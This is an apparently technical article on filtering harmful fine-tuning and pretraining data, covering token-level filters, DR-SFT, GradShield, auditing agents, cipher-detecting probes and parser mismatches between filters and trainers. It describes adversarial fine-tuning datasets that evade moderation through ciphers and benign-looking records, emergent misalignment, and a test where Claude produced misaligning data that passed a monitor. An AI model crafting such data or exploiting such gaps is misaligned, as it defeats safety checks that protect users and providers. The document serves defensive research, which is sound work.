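In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could reproduce names that occurred only in their inputs. They used about 26,000 German hospital discharge reports to train seven models to write follow-up plans. They gave each model the text that preceded a patient's or doctor's name, along with the name's first letter, and counted correct completions. The count rose in all four models with up to 3 billion parameters and fell in all three larger ones. The smallest Llama went from 25 correct completions to 91, but the 91 covered only 15 different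 names, so it had mainly become more likely to repeat the same ones. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 83 to 48.

These figures compare models before and after fine-tuning, not models trained with and without a mask, so they don't show how much a mask helps. They do suggest that whether names in the inputs leak depends heavily on the model.

### One verdict for many tokens

Suppose a 2,000-token conversation contains one harmful sentence of 20 tokens. A filter that judges whole examples can either reject the conversation and discard 1,980 harmless tokens, or accept it and let the model train on the harmful sentence. Splitting the text into chunks, as filters do with long documents, discards fewer harmless tokens but leaves the same choice within each chunk.

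*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) describes a way to use an ordinary guard model to find roughly where a reply becomes unsafe. The guard model scores the first few words, then rescores the reply with a few more words added each time until it reaches the end. Trainers can use these scores to decide how much the model should learn from each part of the reply. Each check includes all the preceding words, so the guard model still scores the text in context. But checking a 400-word reply every ten words takes 40 calls to the guard model instead of one.

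The level at which data is judged also affects accuracy. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, found that guard models can detect far fewer harmful examples when a record mixes harmful and harmless material. Their defense, Dual-Reference SFT (DR-SFT), works during training and does not depend on a verdict about the whole record. It is in effect a loss mask with values anywhere between 0 and 1.

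1. The developer keeps a fixed copy of a model that refuses harmful requests. This is the safe reference.
2. The developer trains another copy on toxic data until it loses its safety training. This is the unsafe reference, which also stays fixed from then on.
3. For each token of an example answer, the software computes the probability a that the safe reference gives it and the probability b that the unsafe reference gives it.
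4. It combines the two into a control value, η = 1 − 4 · min(a / (a + b), ½).
5. The trainer multiplies the usual update for that token by about (1 − η) / 2.

The full formula contains another factor that depends on the model in training, but at the researchers' setting this stays very close to one half, which gives the approximation in the last step. Three invented tokens show the effect:

| Safe reference (a) | Unsafe reference (b) | η | Share of the usual update |
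|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | −1 | 100% |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 4% |

The two references mostly agree about harmless text, so the model learns it as usual. They disagree most about words that only a model without safety training would write, so those words have almost no effect on training.

The researchers trained three models on records that mixed harmful material with either math problems or conversation summaries. The next table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded afterward. Constrained SFT is an earlier defense that mainly protects the first few tokens of an answer.

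| Model | Harmless part | Ordinary training | Constrained SFT | DR-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Math | 42.2% | 20.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Math | 81.2% | 51.8% | 33.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Math | 91.5% | 51.8% | 42.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Summaries | 77.2% | 74.7% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Summaries | 83.3% | 74.1% | 40.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Summaries | 90.0% | 82.7% | 75.4% |

DR-SFT was the best defense in every row, and models trained with it scored within 2.6 points of ordinary training on the useful task. But only Llama with math problems was nearly safe, and Gemma with summaries was hardly protected. When the harmful examples were separate records, DR-SFT kept the success rate below 4 percent for all three models on the same test, so mixing still weakened DR-SFT even though it was designed to withstand mixing.

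One reason may be that, in An and colleagues' measurements, DR-SFT mainly suppresses the opening tokens of a harmful answer. Once an answer begins harmfully, even a safe model may predict a harmful continuation. The two references then agree, so the model being trained learns the later tokens almost normally.

In DR-SFT, the references read the same token sequence as the model in training, after templating and truncation, so no separate extraction step can produce different text. The comparison with other defenses does not capture this advantage. However, the method scores only the answer tokens, so the masked input receives no score of its own. The unsafe reference must also have learned the relevant kind of harm. If its toxic training data covered insults but not fraud, the two references might not differ on fraud, and the model would learn it. Developers also have to train the unsafe reference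 and run both references over the data.

### Filtering pretraining data token by token

Pretraining normally has no questions and answers to separate, and every token counts toward the loss, but a filter can mask individual tokens. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tried this on a large scale in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to produce models that knew little about medicine but still knew biology.

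They first needed examples of medical tokens, which human annotators would have been slow to label. They used a sparse autoencoder, which broke down the internal activity of Google's Gemma 2 9B into thousands of features, many of which responded to a recognizable subject. One language model described each feature and another picked out those related to medicine. About 600 remained after a quality check.

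A token counted as medical if two or more of these features activated on it at least four standard deviations above their average. The software then added any neighboring tokens that activated at least one medical feature, and repeated this until there were none left to add. The label could therefore cover the whole phrase "insert the catheter", not just "catheter".

This method took too much computation to run on an entire pretraining dataset, so the researchers used its labels to train a small classifier. A word such as "virus" may be a medical term or a computer security term, and the words after it can be as useful for telling which as the words before it. The researchers therefore combined two language models, one that processes text from left to right and one that processes it from right to left. On web documents, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for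 one based on ModernBERT-Large, the model that O'Brien and colleagues had used to filter whole documents.

Rathi and Radford also had to convert the labels to a different tokenizer, because Gemma splits text differently from the models they trained. If a medical token from Gemma covered only part of a token in the new vocabulary, they labeled the whole new token as medical. This errs on the side of removing slightly too much.

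They tried both loss masking and removal on flagged tokens. Removal also replaces each flagged token with a special "hidden" token, so the model can't read the original either. Masking keeps the surrounding sentences coherent, while removal leaves gaps in them but gives the model nothing medical to learn from.

Filtering tokens did less unintended damage than removing documents. The researchers trained models of 521 million parameters after filtering between 3 and 50 percent of the tokens from the data. For the same loss of medical ability, models trained with token filtering predicted biology texts better than those trained with document filtering, even though documents are easier to classify (F1 score of 0.941). If an article on farming contains one paragraph about food poisoning, a document filter must either remove the whole article or keep the paragraph.

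The difference grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size in the study, a model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the model matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, but their results in other sciences and the humanities did not noticeably suffer.

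Removal was also harder to undo than masking. The researchers continued training the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical text and measured how much text each needed to catch up with an unfiltered model. The model trained with tokens removed needed about four times as much as the one trained with tokens masked. This fits the fine-tuning results, since a model that reads masked words as context learns something about them. Masking alone is therefore the weaker choice for a developer who wants to keep knowledge out of a model.

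Rathi and Radford tested whether a model that knows nothing about a dangerous subject is harder to teach to refuse questions about it. They trained models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model pretrained with tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused ordinary ones. The model pretrained with tokens masked refused slightly fewer medical questions than the unfiltered model. The model pretrained with document filtering could barely tell the two kinds of question apart.

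### Labeling errors and cost

The final classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on about 11 percent of tokens. To measure the effect of such errors, the researchers randomly flipped some of its decisions and trained models on the result. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and each further increase had a smaller effect. A lower threshold can compensate for a poor classifier by catching more medical tokens, but it also removes more harmless text, which makes the models worse at everything, though larger models tolerated this better.

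Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents, where each token inherited the label of the text around it, were only slightly worse than those trained on more detailed labels. This suggests that token classifiers could also work for subjects where no suitable autoencoder exists.

Running the classifier takes a small fraction of the computation for pretraining. As a rule of thumb, training a model takes roughly three times as much computation per parameter and token as running it. If each of the classifier's two halves has 224 million parameters, checking the data for the 1.8-billion-parameter model would take about 8 percent of the computation needed to train it. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the share would be well under 1 percent. A token filter has to process all the data, whereas *Deep Ignorance* used a word search first, so the classifier didn't have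 to process most documents.

The results for medicine may not carry over to every kind of harmful text. Medical writing has its own vocabulary, so many of its tokens are recognizable individually. An insult or a threat can consist entirely of ordinary words, so the label has to apply to their combination. The classifier also detects text about a subject, which is not quite the same as text that makes a model better at it. A passage on laboratory statistics could improve a model's medical skills without containing any medical terms, and a filter that classified every token correctly would still let it through.

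## Harmful training data that a correct reading does not reveal

A filter can still accept harmful data even when it reads exactly what the model trains on, including the template's additions and the loss mask. The filter evaluates the content of each record, but the effect of training on that record also depends on what the model already does and on the other records in the dataset. The filter therefore can't detect harm that doesn't appear in the text.

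### Ordinary data that weakens refusals

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two popular collections of general questions and answers, using versions without any safety-related questions. Both models then fulfilled substantially more of the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench than they had before this training, whichever collection they had trained on. The size of the effect varied a lot. In the most extreme case, training runs that differed only in their random seed produced models that fulfilled from 73 to 82 percent of the requests.

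To find out whether the data or the training procedure was responsible, the researchers had Llama answer the same questions itself and then trained it on its own answers. This did far less damage, and with one of the collections, the first pass through the data made the model slightly safer. A content filter would have little basis for separating the two sets of answers, because they differed mainly in how new they were to Llama, which can't be determined from the text. The researchers ran this control only on Llama, the smaller of the two models.

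Fraser and colleagues got the opposite result when they tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service. The tuned models were safer on average than the original, which the researchers attribute to safeguards OpenAI adds behind the scenes. But when a tuned model complied with a request for hate speech, it sometimes wrote threats and insults that the original had not.

### Harm that depends on the whole dataset

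Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, collected eight datasets from published attacks on fine-tuning services. OpenAI's moderation model flagged no records in most of them. In one of the exceptions, 1 percent of the records were malicious, but the moderation model flagged only harmless ones. All eight datasets still produced models that gave harmful answers, and all eight models got past the defenses of OpenAI's service.

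Some of these datasets hid harmful material in a code that the model learned from other records. The filter and the trainer received the same characters, but only the trained model could interpret them. A filter that checks each record separately cannot learn the code.

Other datasets cause harm well beyond their subject. Researchers found that training GPT-4o only on insecure code made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites later studies that produced the effect with harmless or unrelated data. According to one explanation summarized in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), a model can fit narrow bad examples either by learning the narrow habit or by becoming worse in general, and the general solution is more stable and gives a lower loss.

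*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic asked one of its Claude models to produce data that would misalign a small research model after training but get past a monitor resembling Anthropic's production monitors. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded. The test deliberately favored Claude, which could practice against the monitor, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defenses. The result shows that such data exists, but not that an outsider could easily produce it.

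### Forecasting the effect of a dataset

Even a capable reader may not be able to predict the damage from the text. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on combinations of 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. Leading language models received a description of the target model and 100 of the training examples, then estimated the probability that training would make the failure significantly more common. On a test in which half the combinations led to the failure, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 percent of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0 percent, about the same as guessing.

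The researchers' own forecaster was right 69.7 percent of the time. It used an agent that could search the whole dataset and write a report on any corrupting patterns. A language model then scored how strongly the data pushed toward the failure in question and toward general misbehavior. A simple statistical model combined these scores with how often the failure had emerged in earlier training runs and how prone the target model already was to it. The score for general misbehavior contributed most.

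The dataset explained more of the variation in outcomes than the model or the kind of failure did. Much of the relevant information may therefore be in the data, but spread across many records. A filter could use that information only if it judged whole datasets rather than separate records.

The forecaster's scores also helped a classifier find problematic examples that OpenAI's fine-tuning filter had missed. When the researchers removed the flagged examples from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations, models trained on the remaining data usually did better on multiple-choice safety questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

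### Agents that audit the data and the model

An auditing agent is a language model that uses tools to investigate a fine-tuning job. The agent in Egler and colleagues' study could read individual records, question the model before and after training, and run a standard set of 330 harmful requests. It could also adapt those requests to what it found in the data, for instance by writing them in the dataset's code. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

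The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent. For each combination of tools, it audited each of the eight malicious and five harmless models 20 times. The table shows how many audits of malicious models the agent flagged when the threshold allowed false alarms in 1 percent of audits of harmless models.

| What the agent could use | Malicious models detected |
|---|---|
| The models before and after training | 1.4% |
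| The standard harmful requests | 19.4% |
| Individual training records | 23.1% |
| Records and both models | 20.3% |
| Records, both models and a summary of the whole dataset | 43.7% |
| Records, both models and adapted requests | 47.7% |
| All of the last two rows, and a tool for running code | 56.2% |

The summary helped because the agent normally read one record at a time and could miss a few bad ones in a large file. Another model produced the summary by reading the entire dataset in batches and reporting suspicious records. The summary let the agent detect the attack in which only 1 percent of the records were malicious.

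The 1 percent false-alarm rate is a rough estimate because it represents a single audit out of 100 audits of harmless models. When the threshold allowed no false alarms, the detection rate with all the tools fell from 56.2 to 6.2 percent. Even a true false-alarm rate of 1 percent could be a problem for a large service. If 10 of 10,000 jobs were malicious, the agent would catch five or six of them and wrongly flag about 100 others.

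Some of the false alarms were partly justified. For example, a model trained on harmless Kashmiri text occasionally answered harmful requests, though not very helpfully. The agent had found the kind of damage that Fraser and colleagues measured, but the study counted this finding as a false alarm because nobody had intended the damage.

An audit with access to the records and both models took several minutes and cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning. Audits with more tools cost more. The researchers also had another agent review ten such audits and investigate further. This detected 49.4 percent of the malicious models without any false alarms, compared with 5.6 percent for a single audit with the same tools, but it would cost at least ten times as much.

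### Monitors for coded requests

A provider can also look for coded requests when customers use the trained model. Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, built a monitor that checks the model's internal state instead of the text. After the model has processed a prompt, its state at any layer is a long list of numbers. The monitor, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the products and converts the sum into a probability that the prompt is harmful.

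The researchers fine-tuned several copies of Llama 3.1 70B, each on a different ordinary or malicious dataset. They trained one probe on the internal states of many of these copies, including four that had each learned a different cipher. They then tested the probe on new harmful prompts in those four ciphers and three others.

| Monitor | Average detection rate, seven ciphers | Lowest for any cipher |
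|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation model | below 0.1% | 0% |
| A Claude model told to look for ciphers | 89.5% | 45.8% |
| The fine-tuned model judging the prompt itself | 96.4% | 87.4% |
| Linear probe | 99.4% | 96.8% |

On the ordinary fine-tuned models, the probe classified at least 99.6 percent of test prompts correctly, although the researchers describe its false-positive rates across the benchmark as "low to moderate". It adds very little computation because the model already produces the internal states. But it needs some coded examples in its training data, since a probe trained only on plain text did poorly on ciphers. Adding a single family of ciphers improved it greatly. The researchers did not test it against attackers who try to evade it.

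The probe also cannot misread the prompt, because it uses the state the model produced instead of interpreting the prompt separately. However, it acts only after training, when the harmful model already exists, and only where the provider runs the model.

### GradShield

*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much training on each record would damage a model's safety. It uses gradients, which list how a quantity would change if each of the model's parameters increased slightly.

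Their method first needs a measure of safety that has a gradient. It gives the model a harmful request and compares the model's raw scores for two possible first words:

S = score of "I" − score of "Sure"

"I" usually begins a refusal such as "I cannot help with that", and "Sure" usually begins a harmful answer. A record x then gets the score

h(x) = ∇L(x) · ∇S

where ∇L(x) is the gradient of the training loss on that record, ∇S is the gradient of the safety measure, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The formula leaves out an adjustment that the training software may make to the first gradient. Training moves the parameters against ∇L(x), so one step changes S by about −η · h(x), where η is the learning rate. A high score therefore means that the record makes the model less safe.

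Suppose a model has two parameters, ∇S is (2, −1) and the learning rate is 0.01. A record with a loss gradient of (3, 1) scores 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5, so training on it would lower S by about 0.05. A record with a loss gradient of (1, 2) scores 0, so training on it would leave S almost unchanged. Both results are the same whether or not the record looks harmful.

GradShield first trains on the full dataset and tests the resulting model. If the model passes, the job is finished. Otherwise, GradShield scores every record using the original model, removes those that score above a threshold and trains again. It repeats this if necessary, and rejects the job if it can't find a subset that makes the model safe and useful.

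In the main experiments, Hu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 conversation summaries and 100 harmful records. One set of records was openly harmful, while the other looked harmless but weakened the model's refusals. The table gives the share of harmful requests the trained model did not refuse.

| Filter | Openly harmful records | Harmless-looking records |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 75% |
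| OpenAI's moderation model | 75% | 29% |
| Llama Guard | 7% | 53% |
| GradShield | 1% | 1% |

GradShield hardly affected the quality of the summaries. The researchers do not report how many harmless records it removed. If the scores form a single cluster, GradShield sets the threshold two standard deviations above the average. With a bell-shaped distribution, this would remove about 2 percent of records even if all of them were harmless. This usually does not happen with clean datasets, because the data is not filtered if the model passes the first safety test.

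Scoring takes about as long as one pass through the data, or 25 percent of the time for a typical job with four passes. A contaminated dataset takes about nine passes in total instead of four, because GradShield also has to train again on the remaining records. When half the records were openly harmful, the model still answered 26 percent of harmful requests after one round of filtering and 1 percent after a second.

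GradShield depends on the original model being safe. When Hu and colleagues computed the scores with a model that had already learned from harmful data, the filter stopped working on the same records. GradShield also depends on the safety test, so they exclude coded attacks and backdoors (harmful behaviors that appear only in response to a particular trigger). A model with either could pass the first safety test, and GradShield would then never score its training data.

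Like DR-SFT, GradShield uses the trainer's own calculations, so it reads the same tokens as the model if it uses the same template, truncation and loss mask.

### Testing the model before deployment

Microsoft tests fine-tuned models in simulated conversations, using the same approach as for its base models. A customer whose model fails does not pay for the training. Microsoft publishes no detection or false-alarm rates. OpenAI's equivalent test seems to be quick. In a log that Fraser and colleagues reproduce, it took 13 minutes, after about 42 minutes of training.

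These tests can miss harmful behavior that they do not provoke. Many of Egler and colleagues' malicious models appeared relatively safe on standard harmful requests, and the problem showed only when the researchers adapted the requests to the attack. A fixed set of questions is therefore better at detecting a general loss of safety than at detecting behavior hidden behind a code or trigger.

Chance can also affect the result. Fraser and colleagues found that the same fine-tuned model could refuse a request on one attempt and fulfill it on another. A model close to the limit might pass one test and fail the next.

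### How much reading mismatches matter

These results support an argument that reading mismatches are a minor concern because attackers do not need them. The datasets in Egler and colleagues' study worked against a commercial service, and moderation missed the malicious records even when the researchers submitted the data directly. The evidence that safety filters and trainers read the same record differently comes largely from documentation and from other kinds of software. On this view, a team should spend its time on defenses such as GradShield and tests of the finished model, which can catch harmful data regardless of what the filter read.

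The opposing argument is that mismatches are easier to remove and make later checks less reliable while they remain. Rejecting records with repeated keys takes a few lines of code, whereas the best single auditing agent missed more than 40 percent of malicious models. Content filters are also still useful. Llama Guard reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 98 to 7 percent when the training records were openly harmful, but it could not have done so if the text it checked had differed from the text used for training.

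Auditing agents also depend on reading the data correctly. Egler and colleagues' agent read lines from the stored file, not the text the trainer produced from them. If the trainer used a different field, the agent could adapt its requests to the wrong material. Detection rose from 20.3 to 43.7 percent when the agent received a summary of the whole dataset, which suggests how much coverage can matter, even for a check that also questions the model.

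Some later checks, such as a linear probe and Microsoft's test of the finished model, don't read the training file, so mismatches don't weaken them. But these checks can't identify which records to remove.

How much removing mismatches helps depends on where the harmful data comes from. If a service removes its mismatches, an attacker with several methods loses only one of them. In web text collected for pretraining, though, most harmful passages were written for human readers, not to deceive a filter. A content filter can recognize many of these passages, so a mismatch that keeps it from reading them lets through text it would otherwise have caught. Removing mismatches also makes the remaining failures easier to diagnose. If a harmful record gets through, the team knows that the filter misjudged it and can work on the filter instead of searching the pipeline for a step that read the record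 differently.

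## Testing and building pipelines so that filter and trainer agree

A training pipeline can adopt most of the remedies that language-theoretic security offers for parser differentials. Momot and colleagues advise developers to define exactly which inputs a program accepts, check each input completely before any other code uses it, and reject whatever fails. They estimated that such rules would have prevented 35 of the 47 security bugs reported in OpenSSL between January 2015 and June 2016, though they advocate the method and based the estimate on their own reading of the bug reports.

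For a fine-tuning file, a JSON parser does only part of this job, because JSON allows far more than a trainer needs. The rest requires a schema, a written description of the allowed fields and values. It might require each record to hold one list called "messages", and each message to hold a text and a role of system, user or assistant. The program that checks files against the schema rejects any other field and any repeated key. An engineer who wanted to train on annotators' notes would have to add "notes" to the schema first, and the team could update the filter in the same change.

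After the check, one program parses the record and passes the result to both the filter and the trainer. The fix for the Android signature bugs eventually included this step, so the phone used the same parser to verify a package and to install it. If the filter and the trainer cannot share a parser, developers can generate both parsers from one grammar. Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues (2021) recommend this in *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate*, but concede that, as far as they know, few developers have adopted language-theoretic methods.

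Momot and colleagues warn against silently repairing bad input, because two programs can repair it differently. pypdf's *Robustness and strict=False* describes two modes of a Python library for PDF files. Strict mode raises an error if a file breaks the specification, while forgiving mode does "something reasonable" and logs a warning. If a filter used strict mode and an extractor used forgiving mode, the filter could get an error from a file that the extractor turned into readable text. If the pipeline then treated the error as a clean result, the model would train on unchecked text.

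### The dispute over strictness

Strict parsing conflicts with the robustness principle, one of the oldest rules of internet engineering. The principle, which Jon Postel formulated around 1980, is to "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept". Early networks needed some tolerance to work at all, because specifications were imperfect and programmers interpreted them differently. Many engineers still credit the rule with much of the internet's success.

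In *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, Thomson and Schinazi (2023) argue that tolerating errors does more harm over time, because once enough programs accept an error, nobody has a reason to correct it and every new program has to accept it too. They recommend that programs fail visibly on unexpected input, so that someone notices and fixes the cause. They limit this advice to software that somebody can still update. Some engineers doubted that the advice applies everywhere, so the Internet Architecture Board published the document with "broad but not unanimous approval".

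Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012), in *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, blame misreadings of Postel's principle more than the principle itself. An early version told programs not to object to technical errors "where the meaning is still clear", which does not permit them to guess at an ambiguous message. Their amended version is "Be definite about what you accept." They would still let a program tolerate an unknown error code of fixed length, for instance, because the code does not change how the program reads the rest of the message. Eric Allman had also looked for a middle ground in *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered*, but Sassaman and his coauthors think one exists only for simple formats.

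The case for strictness is unusually strong inside a training pipeline, because one team often controls both the filter and the trainer. It is weaker for data from outside. A fine-tuning customer can correct a rejected JSON file and upload it again, but the author of an old PDF on the web will never learn that a parser rejected it.

Endignoux and Levillain (2017), in *caradoc*, measured how many PDFs a strict parser could read. They collected 10,000 files through random web searches, and the parser, which accepts only a restricted, unambiguous part of the format, could parse 1,465. Their presentation, *Caradoc* (2017), lists common, legitimate features that the parser rejects. Incremental updates, which append changes to a file instead of rewriting it, occurred in 65 percent of the files, and compressed objects in 37 percent.

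A more tolerant mode of the same tool rewrote 9,829 of the files in the restricted form. Only 1,891 of those passed every further check, partly because the tool did not yet support all of PDF's data types.

A pretraining team that used only the strict parser would lose about 85 percent of such files. It would lose far fewer if it rewrote each file first and gave the rewritten version to both the filter and the trainer. The rewriting program may misinterpret a damaged file, but the filter still checks the same version that the model trains on.

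### Searching for disagreements

Teams can't always replace two parsers with one, and a shared parser does not cover the later steps. Differential testing looks for inputs that two programs interpret differently:

1. Generate inputs, usually by altering valid examples.
2. Run both programs on every input under the same conditions.
3. Compare the parsed values as well as any errors.
4. Reduce each disagreement to the shortest input that still causes it, fix the cause, and keep the input as a permanent test.

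In *dippy_gram*, Kallus and Smith (2023) used this method on six Python libraries that split web addresses into parts, such as the scheme (often "https"), the host and the path. Their fuzzer started with 200 addresses from a browser engine's test suite. It altered them by replacing, deleting or inserting a random byte, or by swapping a whole grammatical part of the address.

The fuzzer also recorded which steps in each library's code an input triggered. If an earlier input had triggered the same combination across all six libraries, the fuzzer discarded the new one. Otherwise, it reported any disagreement between the libraries, or kept the input for further alteration if they agreed. This concentrates the search on inputs that make the libraries do something new.

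Earlier fuzzers of this type compared only whether each program reported an error. That would not have been enough for the malformed address ".://example.com", which all six libraries accepted:

| Library | Scheme | Host | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| urllib (Python's own) | . | example.com | empty |
| yarl and Hyperlink | . | example.com | / |
| furl | empty | empty | empty |
| rfc3986 | empty | empty | .://example.com |
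| urllib3 | empty | . | //example.com |

Some of the bugs had ordinary causes. Three libraries read the port number "+8_0", with a space in front, as 80 because they passed the text to Python's general function for parsing integers, which ignores outer spaces and underscores between digits. By the time Kallus and Smith wrote the paper, developers had fixed four of the reported bugs, two of them in Python's standard library, and were reviewing many others.

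Kallus and Smith shortened their published examples by hand. Kallus, Smith and Utley (2023) mention a new minimization scheme in a later presentation, *dippy gram*. A simple minimizer for training records would delete one message at a time and keep each deletion as long as the filter and trainer still disagreed. Engineers can find the cause of a disagreement much faster in a record of ten words than in one of ten thousand.

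### Why a clean result is not proof

A fuzzer can find only the disagreements that its inputs trigger and that it checks for. Kallus and Smith's program ignores an input that triggers the same combination of steps as an earlier one, even if a value in that input makes the libraries disagree. It could therefore miss a bug like Android's, because a program may handle a very large length with the same code as a small one. PickleFuzzer also missed some disagreements, even though it had run for a week without finding new ones. *The Silent Danger in HTTP*, by Mu, Chen and colleagues, describes a larger gap in web research, where existing tools looked for disagreements about requests and overlooked those about responses.

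Testing both programs on a random sample of real records lets a team estimate an upper limit on how often they disagree. If they disagree on a share p of all records, the chance of finding no disagreement in n random records is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. After 1,000 records without a disagreement, a team can be 95 percent confident that the true share is below 0.3 percent. In a dataset of a million records, that still allows up to 3,000 disagreements, far more than the 10 to 100 examples that weakened a model in Stanford HAI's brief. The estimate also doesn't cover records planted by an attacker, who would not choose them at random.

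Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Delta Tokenizer*, compared a fast tokenizer library with the standard one on 3.8 billion web documents, using eleven tokenizers. One release of the fast library produced different tokens in 558 of 41.8 billion cases, or about one in 75 million, so a test on a million documents would probably have found no differences. The 554 cases that Zhang and Cao had saved all involved rare characters that the two libraries treated differently because they followed different versions of Unicode.

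Zhang and Cao also checked that their tests could fail. They switched off one safeguard in their own software, ran 100,000 difficult strings through it, and found 2,115 differences. A broken test can also report no differences, so any team that finds none should run a similar check.

### Testing a training pipeline

A team should run the filter's preparation code and the trainer's on the same whole records, both generated ones and those in its own dataset, and compare the outputs. *Corpus-wide Analysis of Parser Behaviors via a Format Analysis Workbench* (Menon and Woods, 2023) presents tools for this kind of comparison across a collection of files.

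*Plumbline* (2026) describes the closest published test, which compares the tokens and loss masks that training software produces with those from a model's official template and tokenizer. It found 12 problems, 11 of which caused no error and let the loss fall as usual. In one case, the software masked the end-of-reply token for GLM-5.3-Flash, so training did not teach the model when to stop. This comparison found most of the problems before any training run. *Plumbline* does not involve a safety filter, but it confirms that training code can process conversations incorrectly without visible signs.

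*What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends a few quick checks on every loss mask. The mask must have as many entries as there are tokens, and at least one entry must be 1. Text from users, system messages and tool results should have zeros, while the assistant's tool calls should have ones. These checks catch gross errors but would not reveal that a filter had skipped half of a reply.

### Where to put the filter

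A filter can read the stored record, the text after the trainer applies the chat template, or the final tokens with their loss mask. Filtering at a later stage removes more mismatches but makes the result more specific to one model.

| What the filter reads | Mismatches removed | Mismatches that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Stored record, from a parser shared with the trainer | Repeated keys and other parsing differences | Field selection, template, truncation, control tokens, packing, loss mask |
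| Text from the trainer's own template | The above, plus field selection and template | Truncation, control tokens, packing, loss mask |
| Final tokens, decoded, with the mask | All of the above | The guard model's own tokenizer and length limit |

The guard model's tokenizer and length limit can cause trouble in all three positions.

Checking the stored record is still useful because one check can serve several models, and a customer learns about a bad file before anyone spends money on training. But the check covers only the fields the filter selects, and it cannot account for what the template will add or leave out.

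A filter that reads the rendered text avoids those problems if it calls the trainer's template code with the trainer's settings. Otherwise a library may substitute another template, as TRL does for Qwen3. The filter also reads text that the trainer later truncates. This is usually harmless, but suppose a reply describes a myth about bees at length and refutes it in the last paragraph. The filter accepts the reply because of the refutation, but if the trainer then cuts that paragraph, the model learns only the myth.

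Software decodes the final tokens into text with the trainer's tokenizer and labels each passage as material to train on or context. A guard model from another family then encodes that text with its own tokenizer. That tokenizer may still normalize characters, replace a word with an unknown token or reach its length limit, so the pipeline has to check for all three.

Some decoding software can leave out control tokens, and the guard model would then miss the boundaries between speakers. If the tokens are kept, a guard model from the same family as the trained model may interpret them as part of its own prompt. Replacing them with ordinary labels such as "assistant's turn" avoids both problems. A guard model may never have learned to use labels that distinguish trained text from context, so a team would have to test whether those labels improve its verdicts.

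Fine-tuning datasets are small enough that a team can check the final tokens each time it changes the model. The best approach is probably to check the stored record strictly, then decode the tokens and use a check of that text to decide whether to keep the example. In reinforcement learning, where the pipeline passes on the model's token IDs unchanged, the filter can decode those same IDs. In pretraining, it is usually more practical to filter each document before packing, and the team can then compare the filtered text with the text recovered from the finished blocks.

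### An audit with 1,000 harmless records

Suppose a team wants to know how much of its fine-tuning data the filter reads. It writes 1,000 harmless records about birds and rocks and inserts a unique marker string, such as "marker-0417-03", about every hundred tokens. The numbers identify the record and the position. The audit then has four steps:

1. Run the records through the real filter and save the text after extraction, after cutting and after tokenization. For the last of these, decode the filter's own tokens, which reveals any words it replaced with an unknown token.
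2. Run the records through the trainer's data code, stop before the model is updated, and save the token numbers and the loss mask.
3. Decode the trainer's tokens, list the markers in them, and note which ones count toward the loss.
4. For every marker that the trainer uses and the filter did not read, find the first stage at which the filter lost it.

These invented results show what the team might find:

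| Type of record | Records | Markers the trainer uses | Markers the filter also read | Cause of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short conversations | 600 | 3,000 | 3,000 | None |
| Reasoning in a separate field | 100 | 1,000 | 600 | Filter ignores the field |
| Long conversations | 100 | 8,000 | 4,000 | Filter's length limit |
| Rare characters | 100 | 500 | 480 | Unknown tokens |
| Repeated keys | 100 | 500 | 400 | Filter keeps the first value, trainer the last |
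| Total | 1,000 | 13,000 | 8,480 | |

The markers are evenly spaced, so they can be used to estimate coverage, the share of the training tokens that the filter read. Coverage is about 8,480 / 13,000, or 65 percent.

The filter missed 4,520 markers. Suppose 2,000 of them, half of those it missed in the long conversations, were in users' messages and the rest were in the assistant's replies. Then the 2,520 markers in the replies counted toward the loss, and the model read the other 2,000 as context. The team might fix the replies first, but the filter needs to read both the replies and the users' messages.

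The long conversations account for most of the gap. If the team splits them into chunks so that the filter reads all of them, coverage rises to 12,480 / 13,000, or 96 percent. A release rule based on average coverage could approve this pipeline, but 220 of the 1,000 records would still contain text that the filter never read if the 20 markers lost to unknown tokens were in 20 different records.

A safer rule looks at each record. The team could release the pipeline only if it meets four conditions:

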